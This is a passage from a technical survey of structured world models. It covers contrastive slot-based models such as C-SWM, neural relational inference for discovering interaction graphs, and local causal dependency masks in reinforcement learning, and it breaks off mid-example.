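| One undivided vector | 54.5 | 34.4 | 24.1 |
| Pixel loss in place of contrastive loss | 49.9 | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| Autoencoder with separate transition model | 98.7 | 36.1 | 6.5 |
| Variational autoencoder with separate transition model | 94.2 | 14.1 | 1.4 |

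Slots alone did not help, since the version with a pixel loss kept its slots and messages and still scored 1.4%. The contrastive loss with an undivided vector did better, but its results varied widely across four training runs, with a standard error of 11.2 points. Results were similar on 3D blocks, which follow the same rules but are seen at an angle and can partly hide one another. C-SWM again reached 99.9%, and the pixel-loss version reached 3.1%. C-SWM's lead was much smaller on a simulation of three bodies attracting each other by gravity, where it scored 75.5% after ten steps and the autoencoder scored 67.9%.

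Each slot in the grid worlds has only two numbers, so Kipf and colleagues could plot it. They moved one object around while the others stayed still, marked every encoding as a point, and drew a line for every predicted move. The points formed a grid like the real one, though rotated or mirrored at random, and the lines connected neighbouring points. Where another object blocked the way, the model correctly predicted that the move would have no effect, even though the transition model doesn't receive the image. On 3D blocks, the grids for the different objects were almost the same, so the slots shared a format. The version with a pixel loss did not produce these grids.

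Because of the rotation, neither number in a slot has to be the horizontal position. The coordinates mix as they did in the earlier example with $u$ and $v$, but now only within one object. A few labelled positions would be enough to undo the mixing.

### What ties a slot to an object

The contrastive loss does not require different slots to hold different objects. If both slots in the worked example described the red block, $H$ and $\tilde{H}$ would each be the average of two equal numbers, and the loss would be the same as with one such slot. Kipf and colleagues acknowledge that in the three-body simulation, C-SWM could store identical content in every slot and ignore interactions. It would then function as an unstructured world model.

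In the grid worlds, the actions largely rule this out. When the agent moves the red block, only slot 1 receives the action. A second copy of the red block in slot 2 would receive four zeros and a message that doesn't include the action, so its predicted position would be wrong. C-SWM gets no labels for the image, but each action comes already assigned to the slot that should change. This is a substantial hint that a robot sending commands to its own joints wouldn't have.

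The hint is missing from the Atari games, where Kipf and colleagues copied the same action to every slot, and from the three-body simulation, which has no actions. In both, which objects the slots represented could vary between training runs, whereas results in the grid worlds were stable. Kipf and colleagues also found the Atari slots harder to interpret, which they attributed to objects with different roles, actions that affect many objects indirectly, and several objects that look alike.

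Scores on Atari were low. In Pong, one slot did best on ten-step prediction with 11.5%, ahead of three slots (9.5%) and five (5.3%), so it is unclear what should count as an object there. In Space Invaders, five slots scored 11.8%, while one and three both scored 6.0%. These rankings come from only four runs each. Biza, van der Pol and Kipf (2021) trained the same model 20 times in *The Impact of Negative Sampling on Contrastive Structured World Models*. Three slots did about as well as one slot in Pong (9.1% and 8.9%) and five slots in Space Invaders (17.0% and 16.3%).

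A different loss can make slots coordinate without help from the actions. *Learning Object-Centric Video Models by Contrasting Sets* (Löwe, Greff and colleagues, 2020) combines all the slots into one vector for the whole scene and applies the contrastive loss to that vector. If two slots both describe the red ball and none describes the blue one, the scene is harder to tell apart from others. On videos of three bouncing balls, with Slot Attention as the encoder, this loss raised FG-ARI from 0.168 to 0.753, compared with 0.852 for training on pixels. With an encoder like C-SWM's, the new loss made no clear difference (0.387 against 0.352), so the encoder must have been part of the problem.

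### Identical objects and random events

C-SWM's extractor identifies objects by their appearance, so if a scene has two identical red circles, the feature map for red circles responds to both and the encoder merges them into one slot. The same problem occurs on every screen of Space Invaders, which has rows of matching aliens.

In *Slot Structured World Models*, Collu, Majellaro and colleagues (2024) replaced the extractor with Slot Attention, whose slots compete for each location and can therefore take one circle each. They trained it separately by reconstructing images and then froze it. Since a frozen encoder can't collapse, they dropped the negative samples. They tested the model in a small arena where an agent pushes shapes into each other, sometimes in a chain. To let a push travel down the chain, they repeated the messages several times per step, and they made the same change to C-SWM.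 After ten steps, the new model scored 68.3% on chains of collisions and C-SWM scored 19.3%. C-SWM had scored 100% on its training data, so it had learned to tell those images apart without learning the shapes well enough to predict new collisions. Training by reconstruction brings back the pixel loss, but this does little harm in an arena with a plain black background.

The same experiments expose a weakness in Hits at Rank 1. When Collu and colleagues gave C-SWM two maps per object instead of four, it scored 100% in every test at every horizon, even though its encoder had captured almost nothing useful and successive states differed by only about 0.00001. The score depends on which encoding is nearest, not on what the encodings contain. The grids in the plots also support the original 2D shapes result, as does a decoder that Kipf and colleagues trained afterwards, which drew the predicted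 scenes almost perfectly.

C-SWM also assumes that the current state and action fully determine the next state. Kipf and colleagues tested this by making one of the five shapes move at random, and the ten-step score fell from 99.9% to 90.4%. The model also has no memory. In environments with moving objects, it receives two successive frames, so it can estimate speeds but can't represent an object that was last visible before those frames.

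### Choosing negative samples

The loophole in the worked example also appeared in practice. Biza and colleagues changed the 2D shapes environment so that two of the five objects could never move, and C-SWM's ten-step score dropped to 14.0%. The model represented the two fixed objects and left out the three that moved, even though its loss was intended to avoid wasting capacity on static scenery. Most negative samples came from other episodes, and two fixed objects have 600 possible placements, so their positions were nearly always enough to tell one episode from another.

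Drawing half of the negative samples from the same episode solved this problem. The fixed objects look the same in both images, so the encoder has to use the moving ones to tell the images apart. The score rose to 95.8% on 2D shapes, and from 9.9% to 68.2% on 3D blocks with two fixed objects. On the Atari data, where every episode started from the beginning of the game, Biza and colleagues took negative samples from other episodes at the same time step, since those images tend to be similar. This raised the score for one slot in Pong from 8.9% to 28.2%, and for three slots in Space Invaders from 17.0% to 37.6%.

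Harder negative samples aren't always better. If they all come from the same episode, the encoder can leave out anything that stays constant during an episode, including things that matter for later rewards. Biza and colleagues also collected more varied Atari data, starting from many different points in the games. With five slots in Space Invaders, ordinary C-SWM picked out the right state from among states in other episodes 96.4% of the time, but from among states in the same episode only 17.5% of the time. Episodes had only ten steps, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. When half the negative samples came from the same episode, the first score fell to 46.5% and the second rose to 37.7%. In Pong, the same change lowered both scores. What C-SWM represents therefore depends heavily on its negative samples, and anyone interpreting its slots would need to know how those samples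 were chosen.

### New colours and readable positions

Because the extractor relies on appearance, it can be expected to struggle with unfamiliar objects. Ramakrishnan, Cotton and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization properties of contrastive world models*, trained C-SWM on the same kinds of scene and then tested it with new colours, new shapes, and new combinations of familiar colours and shapes. With one altered object, one-step predictions stayed close to normal. Scores fell as more objects changed and as rollouts got longer. Maps that had each matched one object now mixed several, and the transition model updated several slots when only one object had moved. Someone who had worked out what each slot meant on the training objects could no longer rely on those meanings, even for new combinations of colours and shapes that the model had already seen separately.

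Gupta, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an Interpretable Latent Space in Structured Models for Video Prediction*, tried to make the model's maps readable by adding penalties that push each map towards a single compact blob and discourage overlap between maps. The centre of the blob gives the object's position $p_t$. Another small network is trained to estimate a velocity $v_t$ such that $p_{t+1} = p_t + v_t$. The resulting maps were sharper than C-SWM's in all four test environments and matched the objects' real locations more closely.

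Predictions improved in three of the four, all grids in which shapes bounce off walls and, in one case, off each other. In the three-body simulation they got worse, despite the clearer maps. Gupta and colleagues suspect the cause is their simple velocity network, whose errors feed into the transition model. The transition model takes the slot vectors and the estimated velocities as input, but not the positions, so the position a person reads from the map may not be the one the model uses to predict.

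### What replaced this design

This kind of training may not need slots. In *Next state prediction gives rise to entangled, yet compositional representations of objects*, Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2024) trained C-SWM and an undivided model with the same contrastive loss on five datasets, including 3D blocks and the three-body simulation. The undivided model matched C-SWM and often beat it. This is hard to reconcile with the 24.1% that Kipf and colleagues reported for an undivided vector, but the networks differed, and Saanum and colleagues found that accuracy generally improved with more training data.

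They also changed one object at a time and trained a linear classifier to identify it from the change in the latent state. With enough data, the classifier was almost always right on the two simpler datasets and about 70% of the time on the harder ones. When they trained the encoder to match altered copies of the same image instead of predicting the next state, the classifier did little better than chance. Predicting what changes seems to teach a network about objects, but the undivided model still used overlapping sets of numbers for different objects. It also represented the same action on two objects more similarly than C-SWM did.

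Many newer world models keep C-SWM's idea of predicting encodings instead of pixels but avoid negative samples. DINO-WM predicts the features of a frozen, pretrained vision network, so its targets can't collapse. Maes and colleagues train the encoder and transition model together, with a penalty that keeps the latent states spread out. Neither model has slots. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) argues that most such methods control only overall statistics, such as the variance of the latent state, and that a model can still lose information about how actions change the environment. C-SWM failed in a similar way when its states were well spread out but encoded only the fixed objects and nothing that moved.

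Models with slots now usually get them from pretrained features too. SlotContrast, from *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots* (2024), reconstructs these features and adds a contrastive loss that matches each slot with itself in the next frame. A version that contrasted slots only within one video raised FG-ARI by 5.1 points on MOVi-C, a synthetic video dataset, but left too many slots unused in harder scenes. Nazirjonov and colleagues build their world model on SlotContrast.

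*Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates what an object is from where it is. It uses Slot Attention to extract a set of slots from a few reference frames, then holds them fixed. For each new frame, the model computes a mask for every slot, and the slots weighted by their masks should add up to the frame's pretrained features. The transition model predicts only the next masks. As the red block slides across the table, its slot stays the same and its mask moves. A penalty on similarity between slots discourages the duplicates that C-SWM's loss allowed.

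For planning, Slot-JEPA measures how far each predicted mask would have to move to match the mask in the goal image. When the two masks don't overlap, a pixel-by-pixel comparison gives the same result whether the block is 6 cm or 20 cm from its goal, so it can't guide the arm over long distances. Wen and colleagues report better planning on six flat environments and four robot-arm tasks. They note that a slot may cover several objects, part of an object or the background.

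## Can the relations between objects be inferred from how they move?

The messages in C-SWM's transition model don't directly show which objects interact. *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems* (Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues, 2018) made the links between objects part of the latent state. Its model, neural relational inference (NRI), infers the type of link between each pair of objects from their paths, without training on labelled links.

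In the simplest test, five particles move around a two-dimensional box, and invisible springs join about half of the pairs. NRI gets no information about the springs, not even that they cause the forces. It receives each particle's position and velocity at 49 successive moments, so it doesn't have to find the particles in an image. A world model that starts from video would need a slot encoder to supply these paths, and the inferred links would be unreliable if two slots swapped objects halfway through.

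### A million possible graphs

For every ordered pair of particles $(i, j)$, NRI has a variable $z_{ij}$ that takes one of $K$ link types. Five particles form $5 \times 4 = 20$ ordered pairs, so with two types there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible graphs. Ten particles form 90 pairs and about $10^{27}$ graphs. A spring pulls equally on both ends, so only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ of the five-particle graphs are physically possible, but NRI does not require the two directions of a pair to have the same type.

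NRI avoids scoring whole graphs by treating the pairs as independent once the paths $x$ are known:

$$q(z \mid x) = \prod_{i \neq j} q(z_{ij} \mid x).$$

The encoder then outputs 20 small distributions instead of one distribution over a million graphs, and the model can sample a graph by sampling each link separately. But separate distributions can't represent dependencies between links. Suppose the paths show that particle A has a spring to either B or C, but not to both. NRI can at best give each spring a probability of 50%, and half of the graphs sampled this way will have both springs or neither.

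### From paths to links and back

The encoder is a graph neural network that passes messages between all pairs. Here $x_j$ is the whole path of particle $j$, and each $f$ is a small network:

$$h_j = f_{\text{emb}}(x_j), \qquad h_{(i,j)} = f_e(h_i, h_j),$$

$$h'_j = f_v\Big(\sum_{i \neq j} h_{(i,j)}\Big), \qquad h'_{(i,j)} = f'_e(h'_i, h'_j).$$

The last vector, $h'_{(i,j)}$, has one score per link type, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After one round of messages, a pair's vector depends only on those two particles. If A and B are both connected to C by springs, they accelerate towards C and may seem to attract each other. The second round lets the encoder take C into account.

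The model next has to choose a type for each pair. An ordinary random draw has no useful gradient, so the prediction errors that follow it couldn't train the encoder. Kipf and colleagues used the Gumbel-softmax method, which adds random noise $g$ from a Gumbel distribution to the scores and applies a softmax:

$$z_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}\big((h'_{(i,j)} + g)/\tau\big).$$

Suppose a pair has scores of 2 for type 1 and 0 for type 2, which correspond to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If the noise is 0.3 and 1.1, the scores become 2.3 and 1.1. With the temperature $\tau$ at 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the result is a mixture of 92% type 1 and 8% type 2. At a temperature of 0.1, it would be almost entirely type 1. The noise makes each type score highest as often as its probability implies, and the softmax keeps the step differentiable. For testing, Kipf and colleagues gave each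 pair a single type instead of a mixture.

The decoder predicts the motion from the sampled links. It has a separate message network $\tilde f^k$ for each link type:

$$\tilde h_{(i,j)}^t = \sum_{k} z_{ij,k} \, \tilde f^k(x_i^t, x_j^t), \qquad \mu_j^{t+1} = x_j^t + \tilde f_v\Big(\sum_{i \neq j} \tilde h_{(i,j)}^t\Big).$$

If the encoder assigns type 1 to the pairs with springs, the type 1 network can reduce the prediction error by learning how a spring pulls. A user can also fix one type to send no message, so that it means "no link".

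Training maximises the evidence lower bound, so called because it can't exceed the log-probability that the model gives to the observed paths:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \sum_{i \neq j} \text{KL}\big[q(z_{ij} \mid x) \,\|\, p(z_{ij})\big].$$

The expectation is higher when the predicted paths are closer to the real ones. The KL term penalizes certainty. If two types have equal prior probability, the penalty is zero for a 50/50 guess and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ per pair for complete certainty. Greater certainty from the encoder therefore improves the objective only where it improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. A user who expects few links can give "no link" a higher prior probability.

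A decoder could still predict one short step fairly well while ignoring the links, because a particle moves in nearly a straight line over that time. Kipf and colleagues therefore made the decoder predict ten steps from its own output before giving it the true state again. Over ten steps, ignoring the forces between particles leads to a large error.

### Recovering known links

Kipf and colleagues used three simulated systems, each with 50,000 training examples. In the first, springs connect random pairs of particles. In the second, the particles are electrically charged, so every pair interacts and the task is to tell whether the two attract or repel each other. The third has Kuramoto oscillators, some of which influence each other's rhythm. Guessing would be right about half the time in all three.

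| Links identified correctly (%) | Springs, 5 objects | Springs, 10 | Charges, 5 | Charges, 10 | Oscillators, 5 | Oscillators, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between paths | 52.4 | 50.4 | 55.8 | 51.4 | 62.8 | 59.3 |
| Correlation between LSTM states | 52.7 | 54.9 | 54.2 | 52.7 | 54.4 | 56.2 |
| NRI | 99.9 | 98.4 | 82.1 | 70.8 | 96.0 | 75.7 |
| Encoder trained on the true links | 99.9 | 98.8 | 95.0 | 94.6 | 99.7 | 97.1 |

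The correlation baselines predict a link between two objects when their paths, or the states of a recurrent network (an LSTM) that has processed those paths, correlate strongly enough. They did little better than guessing, even though Kipf and colleagues used the true links to choose the cut-off. On springs, NRI nearly matched the encoder trained on the true links. When a spring-trained model was tested on particles that did not interact, it correctly predicted no link for 98.4% of pairs.

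NRI can misidentify links between charged particles even when it predicts their motion well. With ten particles, the supervised encoder identified 94.6% of the links, so the paths contain enough information to tell attraction from repulsion. NRI identified only 70.8%. It is trained to predict motion accurately, and charges that stay far apart barely affect each other's motion. With five particles, NRI had 18% of the links wrong, but its prediction error after ten steps was only 6% higher than that of a decoder given the true links.

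With five charges, replacing the learned decoder with the real simulator lowered link accuracy to 59.6%, because the simulator caps very strong forces, which leaves the encoder without a gradient. *GraIP* (2026), a later benchmark, reports new runs of both versions. The simulator version again got only 52.6% of the links right, even though its prediction error was less than a tenth of the learned decoder's. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that a graph is correct.

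Larger networks are also more difficult. *GraIP* attributes poor results on them partly to the growing number of different graphs that could produce the same observations. *Interpretable Relational Inference with LLM-Guided Symbolic Dynamics Modeling* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports very uneven results for NRI on networks of 50 objects. NRI's AUC, the chance that a real link ranks above a missing one, was between 96.8% and 99.8% on springs. On oscillators, it varied with the kind of network, from 82.1% down to 50.2%, which is no better than guessing.

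### Walkers and basketball players

Nobody knows the true graph for most real systems. Kipf and colleagues trained NRI on motion-capture recordings of one person walking, with 31 tracked joints. They used four link types, including one that carried no messages and had a prior probability of 0.91. One of the other types mostly connected a hand to the other extremities, especially the opposite hand. Over long horizons, NRI predicted the walk better than a version that connected every pair of joints, and using the skeleton as the graph worked poorly. The inferred links changed with the phase of the stride, and inferring them again at every time step improved the predictions considerably.

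Kipf and colleagues also applied NRI to 12,000 short clips of the pick and roll, a basketball play in which an attacker blocks a defender to free the player with the ball. Each clip had five objects: the ball, the two attackers and their two defenders. One link type mostly joined the ball and its handler to everyone else, and the other mostly joined the remaining three players to each other. This division is sensible, but NRI predicted the play no better than the version that connected every pair. When one type was reserved for "no link", the model still connected all the players.

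### Link types without names

Each link type is only a number with no fixed meaning, so type 1 may mean "spring" in one training run and "no spring" in the next. Kipf and colleagues therefore scored each run under whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. Without true links to compare with, a person has to work out what each type means from the message network's behaviour or from where the type occurs. Researchers also have to choose the number of types before training.

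Giving each pair of objects a single interaction type is awkward when several forces act at once. If a pair can have any combination of three independent interactions, NRI needs $2^3 = 8$ types and has to learn "spring and charge" separately from "spring". Webb, Day and colleagues (2019), in *Factorised Neural Relational Inference for Multi-Interaction Systems*, gave each interaction its own layer of the graph. The encoder splits its scores for a pair into one segment per layer and applies a separate softmax to each. Three layers with two types each need six message networks instead of eight, and each network gets more training examples because it is used whenever its interaction occurs. A prediction can also be right about some of a pair's interactions and wrong about others.

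On particles with both springs and charges, this factorised version identified every interaction between a pair correctly 94.0% of the time, against 89.1% for NRI. Adding a second kind of spring lowered the scores to 63.3% and 57.9%. In that test, the factorised version's advantage came entirely from the charges, which it identified with 97.7% accuracy, against 87.3% for NRI. It was slightly less accurate than NRI on both kinds of spring.

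Webb and colleagues also tried a simpler version that skips random sampling and lets links take any value between 0 and 1. In the system with three interactions, it had the lowest prediction error of the three models, 28% below the factorised version after 20 steps, but its graph was the least accurate, with 45.1% of pairs entirely right.

Webb and colleagues also found that the encoder sometimes used the link variables to store a compressed copy of the paths, which the decoder then unpacked. Such a model reconstructs its input well, but its "links" don't describe relations. To prevent this, they gave the encoder the first half of each path and trained the decoder to predict the second half. Without this change, link accuracy often stayed at chance.

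Lee, Oh and Lee (2021), in *Discovering Latent Representations of Relations for Interacting Systems*, avoided having to choose the number of relation types in advance. Their encoder describes each relation with a continuous vector, and a single message network handles all of them. Clustering the vectors after training gives the types, but doesn't name them. A measure of how well separated the clusters are suggests how many types there should be. The method suits systems like one they tested, in which the springs had 100 different strengths.

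### Links that come and go

NRI infers one graph for a whole recording. A model with a fixed graph could still predict a collision between the red and blue blocks on the table, because the message network receives their positions and could learn to send a push only when they touch. But each pair of blocks would keep the same link throughout, so the graph would not show which blocks were touching at any moment.

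Graber and Schwing (2020), in *Dynamic Neural Relational Inference for Forecasting Trajectories*, gave every time step its own graph. During training, their encoder uses both the past and the future of each path to infer the links at time $t$. The future isn't available when the model has to make a forecast, so a second network learns to predict the links from the past alone:

$$p(z \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(z^t \mid x^{1:t}, z^{1:t-1}).$$

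The forecasting network replaces NRI's fixed prior. The KL term now penalises differences between its output distribution and the encoder's, which trains it to predict what the encoder infers from data that includes later time steps.

Graber and Schwing tested dynamic NRI on two particles that move at constant speed and a third that they push away whenever it comes within a distance of 1. They scored the links with F1, which combines the share of predicted links that are real with the share of real links found. Dynamic NRI scored 54.3 out of 100, about twice ordinary NRI's 27.1, but it still made many errors on a system with three particles and one simple rule. On the walking data, the links to the heel changed as the foot lifted, swung forward and came down, and the model's predictions were more accurate than ordinary NRI's. It could also handle traffic recordings in which cars and pedestrians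 enter and leave, which ordinary NRI can't.

The inferred links can also depend on the choice of coordinates. Rotating a scene by 90 degrees changes the positions and velocities that the encoder receives, but not which objects affect which. Kofinas, Nagaraja and Gavves (2021), in *Roto-translated Local Coordinate Frames For Interacting Dynamical Systems*, rebuilt dynamic NRI to describe the scene relative to each object's position and heading. Given exact headings, the inferred links then stay the same when the scene is rotated or shifted.

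### A useful predictor need not be a cause

*Amortized Causal Discovery* (Löwe, Madras and colleagues, 2020) sets out when a link from A to B can be read as "A affects B". It starts from Granger causality, an older statistical idea under which A causes B if A's past helps to predict B's future. If one link type sends no message, A can influence the decoder's next prediction for B only through a link of another type from A to B, so these links have a Granger interpretation. They match true causes if the data include every relevant variable and no effect happens within a single time step.

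Video can easily violate both conditions. If the arm pushes the red block and the red block pushes the blue one between two frames, the blue block's motion appears in the same frame as its cause. If the arm is out of view while it moves both blocks, one block's path may help predict the other's although neither affects the other. The link between a walker's hands is probably of this second kind, since neither hand moves the other but both follow the same gait.

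In *Structural Inference under Hidden Agents*, Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much unseen objects affect NRI's accuracy. They gave NRI the paths of five particles joined by springs, while other particles in the same system stayed hidden. NRI's accuracy on the links among the visible particles was 89.7% with one hidden particle and 68.8% with five.

Their remedy first estimates the hidden paths from the visible ones, then infers all the links and uses them to improve the estimated paths. It repeats the last two steps several times. This raised accuracy for links between visible particles to 99.7% with one hidden particle and 93.1% with five. With five hidden particles, links between a visible and a hidden particle were right 75.9% of the time, and links between two hidden ones only 57.0%. The method also needs training recordings in which nothing is hidden. When Gong and colleagues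 tried to train the path estimator without the true hidden paths, results were much worse. The method can therefore help when a robot's camera sometimes loses sight of an object, but not when the hidden influence has never been recorded.

### Formulas and blood flow

Liang and colleagues attribute some of NRI's false links to its flexible message networks, which can fit the data even with a wrong graph. They replaced the networks with short formulas built from a list of candidate terms, and a language model proposed changes to the list. Their method scored at least 93% on all 18 combinations of system and network type. For the oscillators, the largest term in the message formula was the sine of the phase difference, which is the true law. But in a model of biochemical reactions, none of the three largest message terms matched the true one, even though the method scored 99.6% on the links.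 A readable formula can be wrong even when the graph is right, because different formulas can fit limited data about equally well.

*Learning Disease-Sensitive Latent Interaction Graphs From Noisy Cardiac Flow Measurements* (Patel, Grujic and colleagues, 2026) treats vortices in blood flow as the objects, a medical application with no true graph to check the learned one against. In 48 simulations of a narrowed aorta, the entropy of the learned graph, which measures how spread out its link probabilities are, rose as the vessel narrowed, with a rank correlation of 0.96. However, the encoder also receives the degree of narrowing as an input and multiplies the link scores by a number computed from it. Some of the correlation could therefore come from that input instead of from the flow, so the result doesn't show that the graph could diagnose a patient whose condition is unknown.

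NRI assumes that the same objects are present throughout, but vortices form and die out, and their number differs between recordings. Patel and colleagues therefore also modified the model to fill the gaps with zeros, ignore them in the loss and predict at each step whether a vortex exists. These predictions were correct 79% of the time for the aorta and 69% for aneurysms, whose shapes vary more from case to case.

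## Can a model learn which objects affect which at each moment?

A red block affects a blue one only while the two touch. NRI can't represent this with its single graph, and the changing graphs in dynamic NRI were often wrong. Research on agents approaches the same problem with a formal description of the environment in which both actions and objects can be causes.

### Factored processes and dependency masks

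Reinforcement learning usually describes an environment as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. The process is factored if the state consists of separate variables and the next value of each depends only on certain current variables and actions, called its parents:

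$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p\big(s_{t+1}^j \mid \mathrm{Pa}(s_{t+1}^j)\big).$$

A variable can be a single number, such as a joint angle, or all the numbers that describe one object, as in a slot. A dependency mask $M$ records the parents, with a row for each current variable or action and a column for each next variable. $M_{ij}$ is 1 if the next value of $j$ depends on $i$.

For two billiard balls that nobody is touching, the mask depends on where they are:

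$$M_{\text{far apart}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{about to collide}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the balls have the same mass and roll along one line without friction. While they are apart, each keeps its own velocity. In an elastic collision they swap velocities, so ball 1's next velocity is the one ball 2 had just before the collision.

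A global causal graph uses one set of links for all situations. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020) point out in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* that it must therefore include a link if one variable can ever affect another, however unlikely that is. On a billiard table, the global graph links every ball to every other, so, like NRI's single graph, it doesn't show which balls are about to collide. A local causal graph covers only a region of similar states and leaves out every link that has no effect within that region.

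The size of the region matters. If ball 1 is about to miss ball 2 by a millimetre, shifting it a tenth of a millimetre changes nothing for ball 2, but shifting it two millimetres closer causes a collision. A missing link therefore means only that small changes to one object would not affect the other, so anyone using the graph to predict the effect of an edit has to keep the edit small.

### Leaving out one variable at a time

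One way to find links is to check whether a prediction gets worse without a particular input. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, use this test to learn a global graph. Their method predicts each variable $j$ from the whole current state and the action, then predicts it again without variable $i$. The average difference in log-probability estimates the conditional mutual information, which is the information about $j$'s next value that only $i$ provides:

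$$\text{CMI}^{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\hat p(s_{t+1}^j \mid s_t, a_t)}{\hat p(s_{t+1}^j \mid s_t \setminus s_t^i, a_t)}\right].$$

If the result reaches a chosen threshold, the method adds a link from $i$ to $j$. For example, a robot might be in a room with a door and a clock. If the model gives the door's actual next angle a probability density of 0.8 with the robot's action as an input and 0.2 without it, the log of the ratio is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, so the action gets a link to the door. Leaving out the clock instead keeps the density at 0.8, so the log is 0 and the clock gets no link to the door.

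Wang and colleagues train one network per predicted variable, because training a separate network for every pair of variables would take a lot of computation. Each network turns every input into a list of features and keeps the largest value at each position across the lists. Setting an input's features to minus infinity leaves that input out, because none of them can be the largest.

Wang and colleagues prove that an exact version of this test finds the true links under several assumptions. The model must observe the full state, no variable may affect another within the same time step, and the next values must be independent of each other once the current state and action are known. The data must also reflect the graph faithfully, which rules out influences that cancel exactly. Neighbouring pixels can easily violate the independence assumption. Wang and colleagues instead used variables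 taken from a simulator.

The method got at least 99.1% of the possible links right in a simulated chemistry task where ten objects change one another's colours. On a table with a robot arm, three objects and three moving markers, it got 90.2% right, which means about 54 errors among $23 \times 24 = 552$ possible links. The graph was still useful when Wang and colleagues moved the markers to unfamiliar positions. Models without a graph became much worse at predicting everything else because they had learned to use the markers, while the model with the graph was almost unaffected.

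Averaging over all the data makes rare contacts hard to detect. Suppose knowing about ball 2 raises the log-probability of ball 1's next state by 3 during a collision and by nothing at other times. If the balls collide in one step out of 200, the average is 0.015, and a threshold of 0.02 would miss the link. A lower threshold would catch it but also let in more false links from estimation error.

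Contacts are also hard to model because they are abrupt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* that networks which output the next state directly tend to smooth over the jump between touching and not touching, which produces wrong links. Their follow-up method, which scores candidate next states and picks the best one, found the links more accurately but still combined them into one graph for all situations.

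### Reading links from attention

Pitis and colleagues looked for local links instead. They trained a transformer to predict the next state of a set of objects and used its attention weights as a mask. Their method, CoDA, multiplies the attention matrices of all the layers and counts every entry above a threshold as a link (0.05 in one environment and 0.02 in another). Attention depends on the current state, so the mask can change from one step to the next.

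They used these masks to make new training data for agents. Suppose that in two recordings, ball 1 and ball 2 move without affecting each other. CoDA can then combine ball 1's movement from the first recording with ball 2's movement from the second. The combination might place the balls in contact, so CoDA computes the mask again for the new state and discards the example if the balls are no longer independent. If four objects move independently in 1,600 recorded steps, there are $1{,}600^4$ possible combinations, or about 6.5 trillion.

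A missed link in the mask can do more harm than a false one. A false link only makes CoDA throw away an example it could have used, but a missed link can create an impossible example, such as a ball that bounces off nothing. A mask that errs toward including links is therefore good enough. For a robot task with two sliding pucks, Pitis and colleagues hand-wrote a rule that objects more than 10 cm apart don't affect each other, and the agent learned about twice as fast.

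Even a correct mask doesn't guarantee valid combinations, because the recordings have to share the same laws of motion as well as the same links. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one with an icy floor. Within each room the floor never changes, so it appears not to affect how things move. But pasting a long slide from the icy room into the dry one produces a movement that could not happen there.

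With 25,000 recorded steps from a version of Pong, adding an equal amount of recombined data raised the agent's success rate from 13.2% to 43.8%. With 250,000 steps, the rate rose from 78.2% to 85.0%. When Pitis and colleagues instead used the same kind of transformer to generate data by predicting next states, success fell to 12.2% with the smaller dataset and 44.2% with the larger one. So a network can be a poor predictor and still be fairly good at identifying which objects are independent. However, this game had only two paddles and a ball. In a second environment, with four bouncing shapes, agents did better with the simulator's true mask than with the learned one, so errors in the learned mask hurt performance.

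Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, explain why attention weights can be misleading. A transformer needs to attend to the true cause, but its training doesn't stop it from attending to irrelevant objects too. The network also multiplies each weight by a value, so the weight alone doesn't show how much an object contributes. Suppose ball 1 attends to ball 2 with a weight of 0.04 and a value of 50, and to the scoreboard with a weight of 0.30 and a value of 0.01. Ball 2 contributes 2 and the scoreboard contributes 0.003, but a weight threshold of 0.05 would keep the scoreboard and drop ball 2. The same caution applies to attention weights inside an agent's policy.

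### Choosing from a list of graphs

Inwoo Hwang and colleagues (2024) penalised links during training and had the model choose its local graph from a learned list, called a codebook. The model chooses by vector quantisation, in which a network encodes the current situation as a vector and replaces it with the nearest entry in the codebook. Situations with the same entry share the same graph. For two billiard balls, two entries would be enough, one for "apart" and one for "colliding".

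A person could read such a codebook one entry at a time, which is harder with a mask that the network recomputes at every step. But ten balls form 45 pairs, and a codebook with an entry for every combination of contacts would soon become too long to inspect. According to Lei and colleagues, the method also needs the true state variables as input, so it can't start from object images.

### Hard attention and the path matrix

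Lei and colleagues designed SPARTAN, a transformer world model that can switch individual connections off completely. In each layer, it computes a score from the query $q_i$ of the receiving object and the key $k_j$ of the source, turns the score into a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma$, and draws a 0 or a 1:

$$A_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big).$$

Object $i$ can receive information from object $j$ in that layer only if $A_{ij}$ is 1. A score of 2 opens the connection 88% of the time, and a score of −4 opens it about 2% of the time. As in NRI, the Gumbel-softmax method makes the random draw trainable. The usual attention weight determines how much information passes through an open connection.

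A single layer's connections don't give the whole graph, because information can travel through an intermediate object. SPARTAN therefore counts the paths through all $L$ layers by multiplying their matrices:

$$\bar A = (A^L + I) \cdots (A^2 + I)(A^1 + I).$$

The identity matrix $I$ is there because each object also carries its own information forward from layer to layer. If $\bar A_{ij}$ is 0, the current state of object $j$ can't affect the model's prediction for object $i$.

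Consider two layers and three objects, in the order arm, red block, blue block. The arm is pushing the red block, which is touching the blue one. In layer 1, the red block receives information from the arm, and in layer 2, the blue block receives information from the red one. Rows are receivers and columns are sources:

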